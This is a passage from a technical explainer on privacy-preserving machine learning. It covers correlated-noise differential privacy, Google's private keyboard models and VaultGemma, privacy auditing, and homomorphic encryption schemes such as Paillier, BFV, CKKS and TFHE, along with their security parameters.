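DP-FTRL arranges the rounds in a tree and adds noise to the sums of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds. The total after seven rounds is the sum of the blocks for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so it contains three noise terms instead of seven. With 1,024 rounds, each update enters 11 blocks, so the noise on every block must be √11 times larger to give the same guarantee. But no running total needs more than 10 blocks, so its noise is at most √110, or about 10.5, times that of a single round with independent noise. This calculation assumes that each phone takes part once.

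The noise added in each round partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds. Matrix mechanisms generalise this idea by setting how much of each earlier piece of noise to subtract. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) writes the noise in round t as a weighted sum of independent pieces z₁, …, z_t. For example, if the noise is z₁ in the first of two rounds and z₂ − ½z₁ in the second, the total noise is ½z₁ + z₂. Each piece must be 12% larger than with independent noise for the same privacy, but the standard deviation of the final total falls from 1.41 to 1.25. The reduction grows with the number of rounds. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) proves the advantage for linear regression and derives a near-optimal pattern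 of cancellation.

The privacy guarantee now depends on how many rounds each phone joins and how far apart those rounds are, and a timer on the phone can control both. It no longer depends on hiding which phones took part in each round.

### Google's keyboard models

In February 2022, Google deployed a DP-FTRL model that predicts the next word for people typing Spanish. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), it was the company's first production model of this kind with a formal guarantee, ρ = 0.81. Xu and colleagues then trained more than twenty others, each with a few million parameters, which is small by current standards. Each training round required at least 6,500 phones and used a noise multiplier of 7. The table shows four of the models that re-rank candidate words while someone types.

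| Language | Rounds | Most rounds per phone | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 870 | 3 | 0.32 | 5.13 |
| French | 1,300 | 4 | 0.61 | 7.31 |
| German | 1,170 | 5 | 0.89 | 9.01 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 430 | 7 | 0.99 | 9.56 |

The Portuguese model needed the fewest rounds but has the weakest guarantee. Google estimated that only 830,000 phones were available for it, compared with 6.6 million for the Russian model, so the same phones were used again sooner.

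These values of ε look high, partly because δ is so small. Since all the noise is Gaussian, ρ converts to μ = √(2ρ). At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack could identify at most 6% of the phones used to train the Russian model and 18% of those used to train the Portuguese one. The guarantee covers one device, so a person who types on two devices has less protection. The guarantee also leaves out the privacy loss from the trial runs Google used to choose its settings.

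Users noticed little difference between the private model and the non-private network it replaced. In live tests in US English, people picked the private model's suggestions 0.39% less often, while its accuracy was 0.11% higher. For Spanish, Google made phones wait 144 hours between rounds instead of 24, which helped to lower ρ from 0.81 to 0.35 while predictions improved slightly. Starting from a model trained on public web pages saved about 1,000 rounds. Google now requires differential privacy for every new neural language model in the keyboard.

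### Who adds the noise

Google's server adds the noise, so users must trust it to do so and to discard what it received beforehand. This arrangement is called the central model of differential privacy. For two of the keyboard models, Google also used secure aggregation, which made training noticeably slower. Users still had to trust the server to add the noise.

In the local model, each client adds enough noise to protect itself before it sends anything. Clients don't have to trust anyone else, but the result is much less accurate than if a trusted server added the noise.

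In the central model, a trusted party counts the people and adds Laplace noise of scale 1, so the error has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 people.

The local version uses randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions. Each person tells the truth with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731 and lies with probability 0.269. The ratio of these probabilities is e, so each answer satisfies ε = 1 by itself. If 3,000 of 10,000 people have the trait, about 4,076 will say yes. The analyst subtracts the 2,689 false yeses expected if nobody had it, then divides by 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 to recover 3,000. The number of yeses has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.731 × 0.269) = 44, so the estimate has a standard error of 44/0.462 = 96 people.

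With a million people, the central error would still be 1.4 and the local error would be 960. Since 960 is only 0.1% of the population, companies with huge numbers of users can collect simple statistics with the local method. Model updates are harder to collect this way, because if each of 6,500 phones added as much noise as the server now adds once, the noise in the sum would be √6,500, or about 80, times larger.

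The shuffle model is a compromise between central and local differential privacy. Each client adds a little noise to its answer and sends it to an intermediary, which removes the names and mixes the answers. An attacker who sees the mixture cannot link an answer to a person. The randomness in the other clients' answers helps protect each person, so each client can add less noise than in the local model. The clients must trust the intermediary not to reveal who sent what. Encryption allows another compromise, in which each client adds only a share of the noise and the aggregator sees only the noisy total.

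The central model does not always give the lower error in practice. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models to match people's survey answers. Randomising the answers before training gave a lower error than DP-SGD at most privacy budgets, possibly because a survey answer is much smaller than the gradient of a large model, which DP-SGD randomises. With Qwen3.5-9B, the lowest error with DP-SGD was 0.145, compared with 0.092 without privacy, and this was at an ε of 513, which guarantees almost no privacy.

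The central model also requires trust that the trainer adds the noise, since leaving it out produces a better model and nobody can see the difference in the result. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers a trainer who cheats in this way while claiming ε = 2. In its tests, cheating in up to 50 training steps brought only minor gains, so a check that catches more frequent cheating would remove most of the incentive.

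### What privacy costs in accuracy

Training with differential privacy can greatly reduce an image classifier's accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results from 2022 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best accuracy with differential privacy was 60% at ε ≈ 1, and exceeding 80% required ε ≈ 8. Ordinary training reaches more than 99%.

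An average score can hide much larger losses for some groups. *Feature Suppression and Differential Privacy for Residential Traffic Classification* (2026) describes a model trained across two homes to recognise types of internet traffic. With DP-SGD, the model still identified common web traffic well, but in one home its scores for media and social networks fell almost to zero. Rare categories have few records to outweigh the noise, and clipping may reduce the influence of unusual examples. The experiment did not separate the effects of noise and clipping, and the score for one category improved.

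Using the private data less often can reduce the loss of accuracy. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) compares two ways to protect a federated system that converts tables into images before classifying them. Adding noise once, when the clients pool their correlations, barely changed accuracy. Adding it in every training round markedly reduced accuracy on all five datasets, though by amounts that varied between the three runs. The two versions protect different things, because noise in the first step does not protect the training that follows.

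Public data helps too, since training on it uses none of the privacy budget. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) presents a method that uses part of the budget to choose which public texts to train on first. In email completion at ε = 1, the method lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 13% compared with an even mixture of public sources.

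### VaultGemma

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to allocate a fixed amount of computation in private training. The researchers trained language models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and used the results to predict the loss for other combinations. With 10²² arithmetic operations and data from 100 million people, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with ten billion without privacy. Private training uses the remaining computation for larger batches and more training.

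For a fixed amount of data and a fixed ε, more computation eventually stops improving the model. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the gains nearly end at about 10²⁰ operations, and further improvement requires more data or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a billion-parameter model well could require data from a billion people, ε ≈ 10 and 10²³ operations.

Google used this work to train VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model. At its release in 2025, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

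Training ran for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. Dividing the noise by the batch size leaves very little on each parameter, but across a billion parameters the noise has a total length of about 0.04C. The average clipped gradient has a length of at most C. With the same noise multiplier and a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about 19 times as long as the largest possible average clipped gradient.

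Training processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter. The dataset contains 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so each sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch, which is why so little noise can give ε = 2.

The guarantee applies to each training sequence separately, not to a whole document or person. The data pipeline can split a long document into several sequences, and it could include the same document up to seven times. Under the group privacy rule, seven identical sequences together have a guarantee of only ε = 14, with a larger δ. The guarantee offers no meaningful protection to someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages.

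The table compares VaultGemma with two non-private models, by percentage of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers estimate that VaultGemma is about five years behind non-private models. It trails Gemma 3 most on recalling facts, and by only three points on a test about social situations. Some of this gap may come from improvements in Gemma 3 that are unrelated to privacy, since VaultGemma uses the older design and data of Gemma 2.

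To test memorisation, the researchers took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed 10% of the text to differ. Every non-private Gemma model they tested reproduced some passages.

Private training also interferes with methods for choosing settings. Developers often find a good learning rate (the size of the training steps) on a small model, then use a formula to adapt it to a large one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the usual formula fails because the noise grows relative to the gradient as a model's layers get wider, so a step of the right total size contains less useful information. The paper's corrected formula keeps the ratio of noise to gradient constant, and in tests on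 models up to GPT-2 it did at least as well as tuning each model separately.

### Private models and invented facts

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model, so the model should not learn facts that appear in only one record. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports that private models tend to replace such facts with false ones, when ideally they would omit the facts altogether.

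They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. They then gave the model the titles of those articles and asked it to write the text. A second language model split the text into single claims and checked them against the real article. They ran the same test on VaultGemma and other models without fine-tuning them. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims.

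| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| VaultGemma (ε = 2) | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 |

On the AI articles, applying differential privacy with ε = 8 removed the whole benefit of fine-tuning. The differences were modest, and on those articles the difference between ε = 16 and no privacy was not statistically significant. Human annotators also found more unsupported claims in the private model's text, although they often disagreed with the automatic checker about individual claims.

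VaultGemma did no better on the science articles than GPT-2 XL, which predates them. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma and did much better, but it has about twice as many parameters, so differential privacy may not explain the entire gap.

Ramesh and colleagues traced the problem to how private models spread probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. In a smaller experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, in 15 passes over the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances in total. The researchers tested only five facts at each frequency, so these thresholds are rough. They did not try training the models to say when they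 don't have an answer, which might reduce the harm.

A consortium of hospitals could still use private training for a classifier that depends on patterns shared by thousands of patients. Private training is riskier for a model that writes discharge summaries, because a model with a low loss can still make false statements. In these experiments, the private models often predicted text better than the non-private ones but made more false claims.

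### Testing a private model by attacking it

Privacy auditing measures how much an attack can actually learn from a model. Researchers had long used membership inference to show that models leak information. In 2020, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea proposed using it to measure how much they leak, according to *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026).

The auditor creates artificial records called canaries, adds half of them to the training data at random and keeps the other half as a control. After training, the auditor attacks the model to find out which canaries it has seen. The definition of differential privacy limits the true-positive rate (TPR) for any false-positive rate (FPR), and turning it round gives a lower bound:

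ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose there are 3,000 canaries in each half, and the attack flags 900 of those in the training data and 30 of the others. The true-positive rate is 30% and the false-positive rate is 1%, so ε must be at least ln 30 ≈ 3.4. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, which allows a true-positive rate of at most 7.4% at this false-positive rate, the claim would be false, perhaps because of a programming error. A real audit also has to allow for chance, since 30 false positives could easily have been 20 or 40.

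Good canaries must be unusual enough for the model to remember but realistic enough for it to learn. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used a language model with increased randomness to write them. Because these texts contain no private data, auditors can read and repeat them freely. The researchers also audited synthetic data, which is text generated by a fine-tuned model for release in place of real records. They trained a second model on the synthetic text, and attacking that model revealed traces of the canaries even when no sentence had been copied.

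Early audits trained a model many times, with and without a canary. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes the move to audits that test many canaries in a single training run. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and Even (2026) audit an already trained model by comparing known training records with records known not to be in the training data. Their method corrects for other differences between the two groups, such as their date, because an attack could pick up such a difference and its success could be misread as a leak.

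Audits can also overestimate how much a model leaks. Auditors often try several thresholds for flagging a record and report the one that gives the highest ε. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) points out that this selection biases the estimate upwards, so even the lower bound may be wrong unless the statistics account for it.

A low audited ε is harder to interpret than a high one. Against ordinary DP-SGD, the best audits come within about 30% of the proven ε, which suggests that the proven value is fairly close to the actual leakage. Modi and colleagues then added a filter that drops outlying records during training. The audited ε fell to about zero and accuracy hardly changed, but the proven ε stayed the same. The filter may reduce leakage, but it is also very good at removing canaries, which are outliers by design, so the audited ε is not an upper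 bound on what other attacks could learn.

The proven bound on privacy leakage may be pessimistic for a model that a company trains in private, because it assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate version. In plain federated learning, the clients do see every version, so a consortium has less reason to expect its true leakage to be below the bound.

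## The homomorphic encryption schemes used in machine learning

A server that adds the noise for differential privacy can read every update before adding it. With homomorphic encryption, clients send ciphertexts, the aggregator computes on them, and only the holder of the secret key can read the result. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978. Nobody found a scheme for arbitrary computations until 2009, but there were earlier schemes that could only add, and federated averaging mostly needs addition.

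### Paillier encryption

Pascal Paillier published the best-known additive scheme in 1999. The key holder picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product, n, along with a number g, usually n + 1. To encrypt a message m, a client picks a random number r and computes

c = g^m · r^n mod n²

where "mod n²" means the remainder after division by n². Take the primes 5 and 7, so that n = 35, g = 36 and n² = 1,225.

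- Hospital A encrypts 4 with r = 2. The two factors leave remainders of 141 and 18, and 141 × 18 leaves 88.
- Hospital B encrypts 9 with r = 3. The factors are 316 and 607, and their product leaves 712.
- The aggregator multiplies the two ciphertexts. 88 × 712 leaves 181.

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so 181 equals g¹³ · 6³⁵ mod 1,225. This is an encryption of 13 with r = 6, so the aggregator has added 4 and 9 without seeing either number.

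Decryption requires the primes 5 and 7, which the key holder uses to compute λ = 12, the smallest positive number divisible by both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1. Raising the ciphertext to the power λ removes the random factor, and 181¹² mod 35² is 561. Subtracting 1 and dividing by n gives 16, which is 12 × 13 mod 35. The key holder removes the factor of 12 by multiplying by 3, because 12 × 3 mod 35 is 1. This gives 48, which is 13 mod 35.

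The random number r makes two encryptions of the same value look different. Without it, an attacker could encrypt every plausible value and compare the results with the ciphertext. The aggregator can also multiply a hidden value by a public whole number k by raising the ciphertext to the power k, which is enough for a weighted average. It cannot multiply two hidden values, so it cannot run a neural network on encrypted data with encrypted weights.

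Because 35 is easy to factor, n must be much larger in practice. For 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, n needs about 3,072 bits, which makes each ciphertext 768 bytes long. Clients can reduce unused space by placing several small numbers side by side in one message, with gaps for carries. A large quantum computer could factor n, which is a reason not to choose Paillier for data that must stay secret for decades. Goldwasser reports in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged national security systems to move faster to methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

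### Learning with errors

The newer schemes rely on a different problem, learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Let s be a secret list of N numbers. An attacker sees many random lists a, each with the value

b = a · s + e mod q

Here a · s is the sum of the products of matching entries, q is a large public number, and e is a small random error. N equations would be enough to find s by ordinary algebra if there were no errors, but each elimination step combines and enlarges the errors until they hide the answer.

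Finding s is equivalent to a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that LWE is at least as hard as the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. To anyone without s, b looks like a random number, so a client can hide a message by adding it to b.

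Plain LWE needs N + 1 numbers to encrypt one. Ring-LWE replaces the lists with polynomials that have N coefficients, where N is usually a power of two. It treats x^N as −1, so the product of two polynomials also has N coefficients. With N = 4, x³ · x² = x⁵ = −x. One polynomial product then masks N numbers, and the ciphertext contains only 2N.

*A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2024) gives a single description of the operations that covers two of the main schemes, BFV and CKKS. The secret key s is a polynomial whose coefficients are each −1, 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo q, and each e is a newly sampled small error.

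- **Public key:** pick p₁ at random and publish (p₀, p₁), where p₀ = −s·p₁ + e.
- **Encryption:** pick a random u with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. Then c₀ = Δm + u·p₀ + e₀ and c₁ = u·p₁ + e₁.
- **Addition:** (c₀ + c₀′, c₁ + c₁′).
- **Decryption:** compute c₀ + c₁·s, divide by Δ and round.

In decryption, the large terms u·p₁·s cancel, which leaves Δm + (u·e + e₀ + e₁·s). The error in brackets is small, and Δ spaces the possible messages far enough apart for rounding to remove it.

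A toy version with a single coefficient shows the arithmetic. Let q = 1,000, Δ = 100 and s = 3, with messages from 0 to 9.

| Ciphertext (c₀, c₁) | c₀ + 3c₁ | Message | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−134, 112) | 202 | 2 | 2 |
| (−65, 156) | 403 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum: (−199, 268) | 605 | 6 | 5 |

Decryption fails once the error reaches 50, because the value then rounds to the wrong multiple of 100.

### Why multiplication is harder than addition

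Adding ciphertexts also adds their errors. According to Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, the error in a fresh ciphertext is at most (2N + 1)·B, where B is the largest error that encryption can draw. With N = 4,096 and B = 20, this bound is about 164,000. If q has 109 bits and messages have 20, decryption tolerates errors of up to about 3 × 10²⁶, so a consortium could add ciphertexts from far more hospitals than it will ever have.

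Multiplying the two hidden values in the toy gives 202 × 403 = 81,406. Dividing once by Δ brings the result back to the usual scale, at 814, which rounds to 8. The error is now 14 instead of 5, because each message has multiplied the other's error:

(Δm₁ + e₁)(Δm₂ + e₂) / Δ = Δm₁m₂ + m₁e₂ + m₂e₁ + e₁e₂/Δ

The numbers in the toy example are too small to wrap round q. Numbers used in practice do wrap round, and in BFV this makes each multiplication increase the error by a factor of very roughly N times the number of possible messages. With N = 8,192 and 65,537 possible messages, that factor is about 500 million.

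The aggregator does not know the hidden values, so it has to multiply the ciphertexts:

(c₀ + c₁s)(c₀′ + c₁′s) = c₀c₀′ + (c₀c₁′ + c₁c₀′)s + c₁c₁′s²

The product has three parts. In the toy example they are (87, −282, 175) after division by 100, and 87 − 282 × 3 + 175 × 9 = 816, which still decrypts to 8. The extra 2 comes from rounding the parts. Another multiplication would make the ciphertext longer again, which relinearisation prevents. The key holder publishes an encrypted form of s² in advance, and the aggregator uses it to turn the third part into an ordinary two-part ciphertext. This adds a little more error.

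Rescaling, also called modulus switching, slows the growth of the error. The aggregator divides both the ciphertext and q by the same number, which shrinks the error too. The error remains the same fraction of q, but it grows less in the next multiplication because that growth depends on its absolute size. Suppose the error starts at 1,000, q is 10³⁰, and multiplying ciphertexts multiplies their errors. The error grows to 10⁶, 10¹² and 10²⁴, and the fourth multiplication ruins the result. If the aggregator divides by 1,000 after each multiplication, the error returns to 1,000 every time while q falls to 10²⁷, 10²⁴ and so on, which allows eight multiplications instead of three.

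Each such step uses up one level. The number of levels limits how many multiplications can be done in sequence, but multiplications done in parallel share a level. Computing x⁸ by squaring three times takes three levels, whether for one number or for thousands.

### Bootstrapping

Once the levels run out, the key holder could decrypt the result and encrypt it again, but the aggregator doesn't have the secret key. In 2009, Craig Gentry showed how the aggregator can do the equivalent without it, which gave the first fully homomorphic scheme. The key holder publishes an encryption of the secret key. Decryption is a computation that takes the ciphertext and the key as inputs, so the aggregator can run it under encryption, using the encrypted key. The output is a new encryption of the same message.

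If the old ciphertext could still be decrypted, the error in the new one comes only from running the decryption procedure, however large the old error was. The scheme must therefore be able to evaluate its own decryption procedure with enough room left for at least one more operation. If it can, the computation can continue indefinitely. The method also assumes that publishing a key encrypted under itself is safe, which nobody has proved from LWE alone.

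### BFV and BGV: exact integers

BFV and BGV compute exactly on integers modulo a chosen number t. A BFV ciphertext hides Δm + e, where the scaling factor Δ places the message m in the high digits and leaves the error e in the low ones. A BGV ciphertext hides m + t·e, so the key holder finds the message by taking the remainder after division by t. BGV depends more on modulus switching, which the original version of BFV does not need.

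Model updates are fractions, so clients must first scale them to integers. In the example of the three hospitals, multiplying the weighted updates by 1,000 gives (40, −10), (−60, 30) and (60, 0). Their sum is (40, 20), which scales back to (0.04, 0.02). Negative numbers are represented modulo t, so −10 becomes t − 10, and t must be large enough that no two possible totals have the same representation.

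Both schemes can pack many values into one ciphertext and compute on all of them at once. For suitable values of t, a polynomial with N coefficients corresponds to its values at N special points, called slots. If N = 2 and t = 5, the special points are 2 and 3, because the square of each is −1 modulo 5. The polynomial 3x has the values (1, 4) at these points, and 4 + 4x has the values (2, 1). Their product is 12x + 12x², which reduces to 2x + 3 modulo 5 with x² = −1. Its values are (2, 4), the products 1 × 2 and 4 × 1. One polynomial multiplication therefore multiplies two pairs of values, and with N = 8,192 it would multiply 8,192 pairs.

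Homomorphic addition and multiplication act on each slot separately. To add up a row of slots, the aggregator rotates a copy of the ciphertext and adds it to the original, then repeats this with the result, doubling the rotation distance each time. Summing eight values takes three rotations. Rotation requires additional public keys, similar to the relinearisation key.

Non-linear functions are hard to compute in BFV and BGV, because the only operations are addition and multiplication. When t is prime, every function of one number can be written as a polynomial, but its degree may be as high as t − 1. For example, testing whether x is zero means computing 1 − x^(t−1), which takes 16 successive squarings when t = 65,537. The two schemes therefore suit sums, counts and other exact arithmetic with few comparisons.

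### CKKS: approximate real numbers

CKKS, which Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017, treats the encryption error like the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. Before encryption, a client multiplies a real number by a scaling factor Δ and rounds the result. After decryption, the key holder divides by Δ, which leaves the error in the last digits. With N = 8,192, B = 20 and Δ = 2⁴⁰, a freshly encrypted value is off by at most 0.0000003 if each coefficient holds one number.

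Multiplying two ciphertexts squares the scale, and rescaling restores it. For example, if Δ = 1,000, ciphertexts holding 3,142 and 2,499 stand for 3.14 and 2.5 with small errors. Their product is 7,851,858 at a scale of 1,000,000. Rescaling divides this by 1,000, which removes digits that the error had already made unreliable. The result is 7,852, which stands for 7.852 instead of the exact 7.85.

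CKKS packs up to N/2 values into a ciphertext for general computation. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues point out that clients can use all N coefficients when the aggregator only adds. They found that CKKS performs comparably to BFV for averaging updates, and with CKKS the clients do not have to convert their updates to integers.

Developers approximate non-linear functions with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range. The sigmoid, a common function in neural networks that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, is close to 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 when x is near zero. This polynomial gives 0.729 at x = 1, where the true value is 0.731, but −2.5 at x = 6, where the true value is 0.998. Practical systems fit better polynomials over wider ranges, but a wider range or higher accuracy usually requires a higher degree and more levels. Developers must also know in advance how large the inputs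 will get, because the aggregator cannot see when an input is outside the range.

*Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes a small network that detects credit card fraud from 82 input values. HEIR, a program from Google, converts trained models into versions that work on encrypted inputs. The input fits in one CKKS ciphertext, and the network is shallow enough not to need bootstrapping. Encryption reduced precision by about two bits. The prediction for the sample transaction was correct, but it took about 4,000 times as long as without encryption.

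Deeper networks do need bootstrapping, which works differently in CKKS because it restores the lost levels without removing the error. The aggregator reinterprets the nearly exhausted ciphertext under a much larger modulus, which adds an unknown multiple of the old modulus q to the encrypted value. It then removes that multiple with a polynomial that approximates a sine wave, since a sine wave repeats at regular intervals. The approximation adds some error, so precision still declines over a long computation.

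### TFHE: bits and lookup tables

TFHE, which dates from 2016, usually encrypts one bit or one small integer per ciphertext. Its bootstrapping is much faster than in the packed schemes and evaluates a function at the same time.

The aggregator writes a table of the function's values into the coefficients of a polynomial. Multiplying the polynomial by a power of x shifts its coefficients. The aggregator shifts them by the encrypted input, without learning how far. This moves the wanted entry to the front, and the aggregator extracts it as a new ciphertext. Each entry is repeated across neighbouring coefficients, so a small error in the input still leads to the right entry. The new ciphertext has a small error that does not depend on the input's error.

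Suppose two ciphertexts each hold a bit. The aggregator adds them to get an encrypted total of 0, 1 or 2, then looks up the total in a table. The table (0, 0, 1) returns 1 only if both bits are 1, and the table (0, 1, 1) returns 1 if at least one is. A lookup takes the same amount of computation for any function of a small number, so comparisons and maximums are no harder than squaring. The result is exact, except for a tiny probability of failure.

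The table must have an entry for every possible input, so it doubles in size with each additional bit of input. Programs therefore split larger integers into blocks of a few bits and pass carries between them. Zama's *Security and cryptography*, part of the documentation for the TFHE-rs library, explains that each ciphertext has padding bits to hold carries. Once additions have used them up, further additions may give wrong results.

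### Choosing between them

*SoK* (Guan et al., 2026) surveys more than 125 works on fully homomorphic encryption and divides the systems into those that process one value at a time, those that process packed values, and hybrids of the two. In all of them, the computer cannot see the data, so a program cannot skip a branch that depends on a hidden condition. Instead, it computes both results, y and z, and combines them as b·y + (1 − b)·z, where b is an encrypted 1 or 0. A loop must run for the largest number of steps any input might need.

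| Scheme | Data | Values per ciphertext | Non-linear functions | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paillier | Exact integers | One, or several small ones side by side | None | Sums of small updates |
| BFV and BGV | Exact integers modulo t | Up to N | Exact polynomials, often of high degree | Exact sums and counts |
| CKKS | Approximate real numbers | Up to N/2 | Approximate polynomials over a limited range | Averaging updates, running neural networks |
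| TFHE | Bits and small integers | Usually one | Exact lookup tables | Comparisons, decision trees, networks with low-precision numbers |

Hospitals that only want to average their updates don't need homomorphic multiplication if each one applies its own weight before encrypting. CKKS or BFV with a small ciphertext modulus q is the natural choice for them.

### Altered ciphertexts and wrong functions

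Homomorphic encryption keeps values secret but does not prevent tampering. Anyone who has the toy ciphertext (−134, 112) can add 300 to its first part. The result, (166, 112), decrypts to 5 instead of 2, and the key holder cannot detect the change. In the Paillier example, multiplying 88 by 36 gives 718, which turns an encrypted 4 into an encrypted 5. A scheme cannot simply reject altered ciphertexts, because the aggregator has to alter them to compute anything.

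Hospitals can sign their ciphertexts, which stops outsiders from changing them in transit. The signatures do not cover the aggregator's result, which is a new ciphertext. The aggregator could leave out hospital C, count hospital A twice, or ignore all three and encrypt its own numbers with the public key. In each case, the clients would decrypt a plausible-looking model. Encryption also does not stop hospital A from submitting its false 15, since an encrypted 15 looks as random as an encrypted 0.40.

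The usual parameters also assume that the key holder keeps decrypted results private, and Zama warns that sharing them can leak the secret key.

### Parameters for 128-bit security

The security of an LWE scheme depends mainly on N, q and the size of the error. According to Bossuat and colleagues, the error usually has a standard deviation of about 3.2. If q grows while the error stays the same, the error becomes smaller relative to q and the secret becomes easier to find, so a larger q requires a larger N. More levels require a larger q and therefore lead to larger ciphertexts.

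The 2018 *Homomorphic Encryption Standard*, a set of recommendations from researchers and companies, gives the largest q that provides 128-bit security for each N. The table shows its limits for secret keys with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. The last column is based on a typical CKKS design, with 40 bits for each level and 120 bits reserved for relinearisation and the final result.

| N | Largest q, in bits | Ciphertext size with that q | Multiplications in a row |
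|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 109 | 0.11 MB | 0 |
| 8,192 | 218 | 0.45 MB | 2 |
| 16,384 | 438 | 1.8 MB | 7 |
| 32,768 | 881 | 7.2 MB | 19 |

Many software libraries adopted these limits, but Bossuat and colleagues now consider them somewhat outdated because attacks have improved since 2018. Their tables use a newer estimate of how much computation attacks require, which lowers the limits slightly, and also cover larger N, so they are a better starting point for new projects. The tables are meant to support a standard that the international bodies ISO and IEC are preparing for BFV, BGV, CKKS, TFHE and a close relative of TFHE.

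The tables leave out sparse keys, in which most coefficients are zero. Many implementations use such keys because they reduce the computation needed for bootstrapping. However, several attacks exploit sparse keys, and the tool that Bossuat and colleagues used cannot estimate how much computation those attacks require. A buyer should therefore ask whether a product uses sparse keys before relying on its claim of 128-bit security. Attacks on simple keys have succeeded in small dimensions. *NoMod* (2025) describes one that recovers keys made of zeros and ones when N is 350, far below the dimensions in the table.

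### Attacks on lattices in 2026

Bossuat and colleagues estimated the security of Ring-LWE as if it were plain LWE, because nobody knew how to exploit the ring's extra structure. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered with AI, that exploits that structure.

The algorithm solves certain problems on module lattices, which are made of k ring components of degree N. Ring-LWE is the case k = 1. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers some of whom Anthropic had briefed in advance, gives the running time as roughly N^(poly(k) · log N), where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. The best earlier attacks took exponential time. If the new algorithm's running time were exactly N^(log₂ N), doubling N from 16,384 to 32,768 would raise it from 2¹⁹⁶ to 2²²⁵, whereas the exponent of an exponential attack would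 double.

CIRG estimates that the attack actually needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, an encryption standard and a signature standard that use module lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes for ordinary computers, and no better attack on unstructured lattices for quantum computers.

CIRG did not estimate how much computation the attack would need against homomorphic encryption, but there are reasons to expect homomorphic encryption to be more vulnerable than ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep N at 256 and gain security by increasing k, whereas BFV, BGV and CKKS keep k at 1 and increase N, which is where the new algorithm gains most. They also use a much larger q relative to the error. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that all these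 quantities strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

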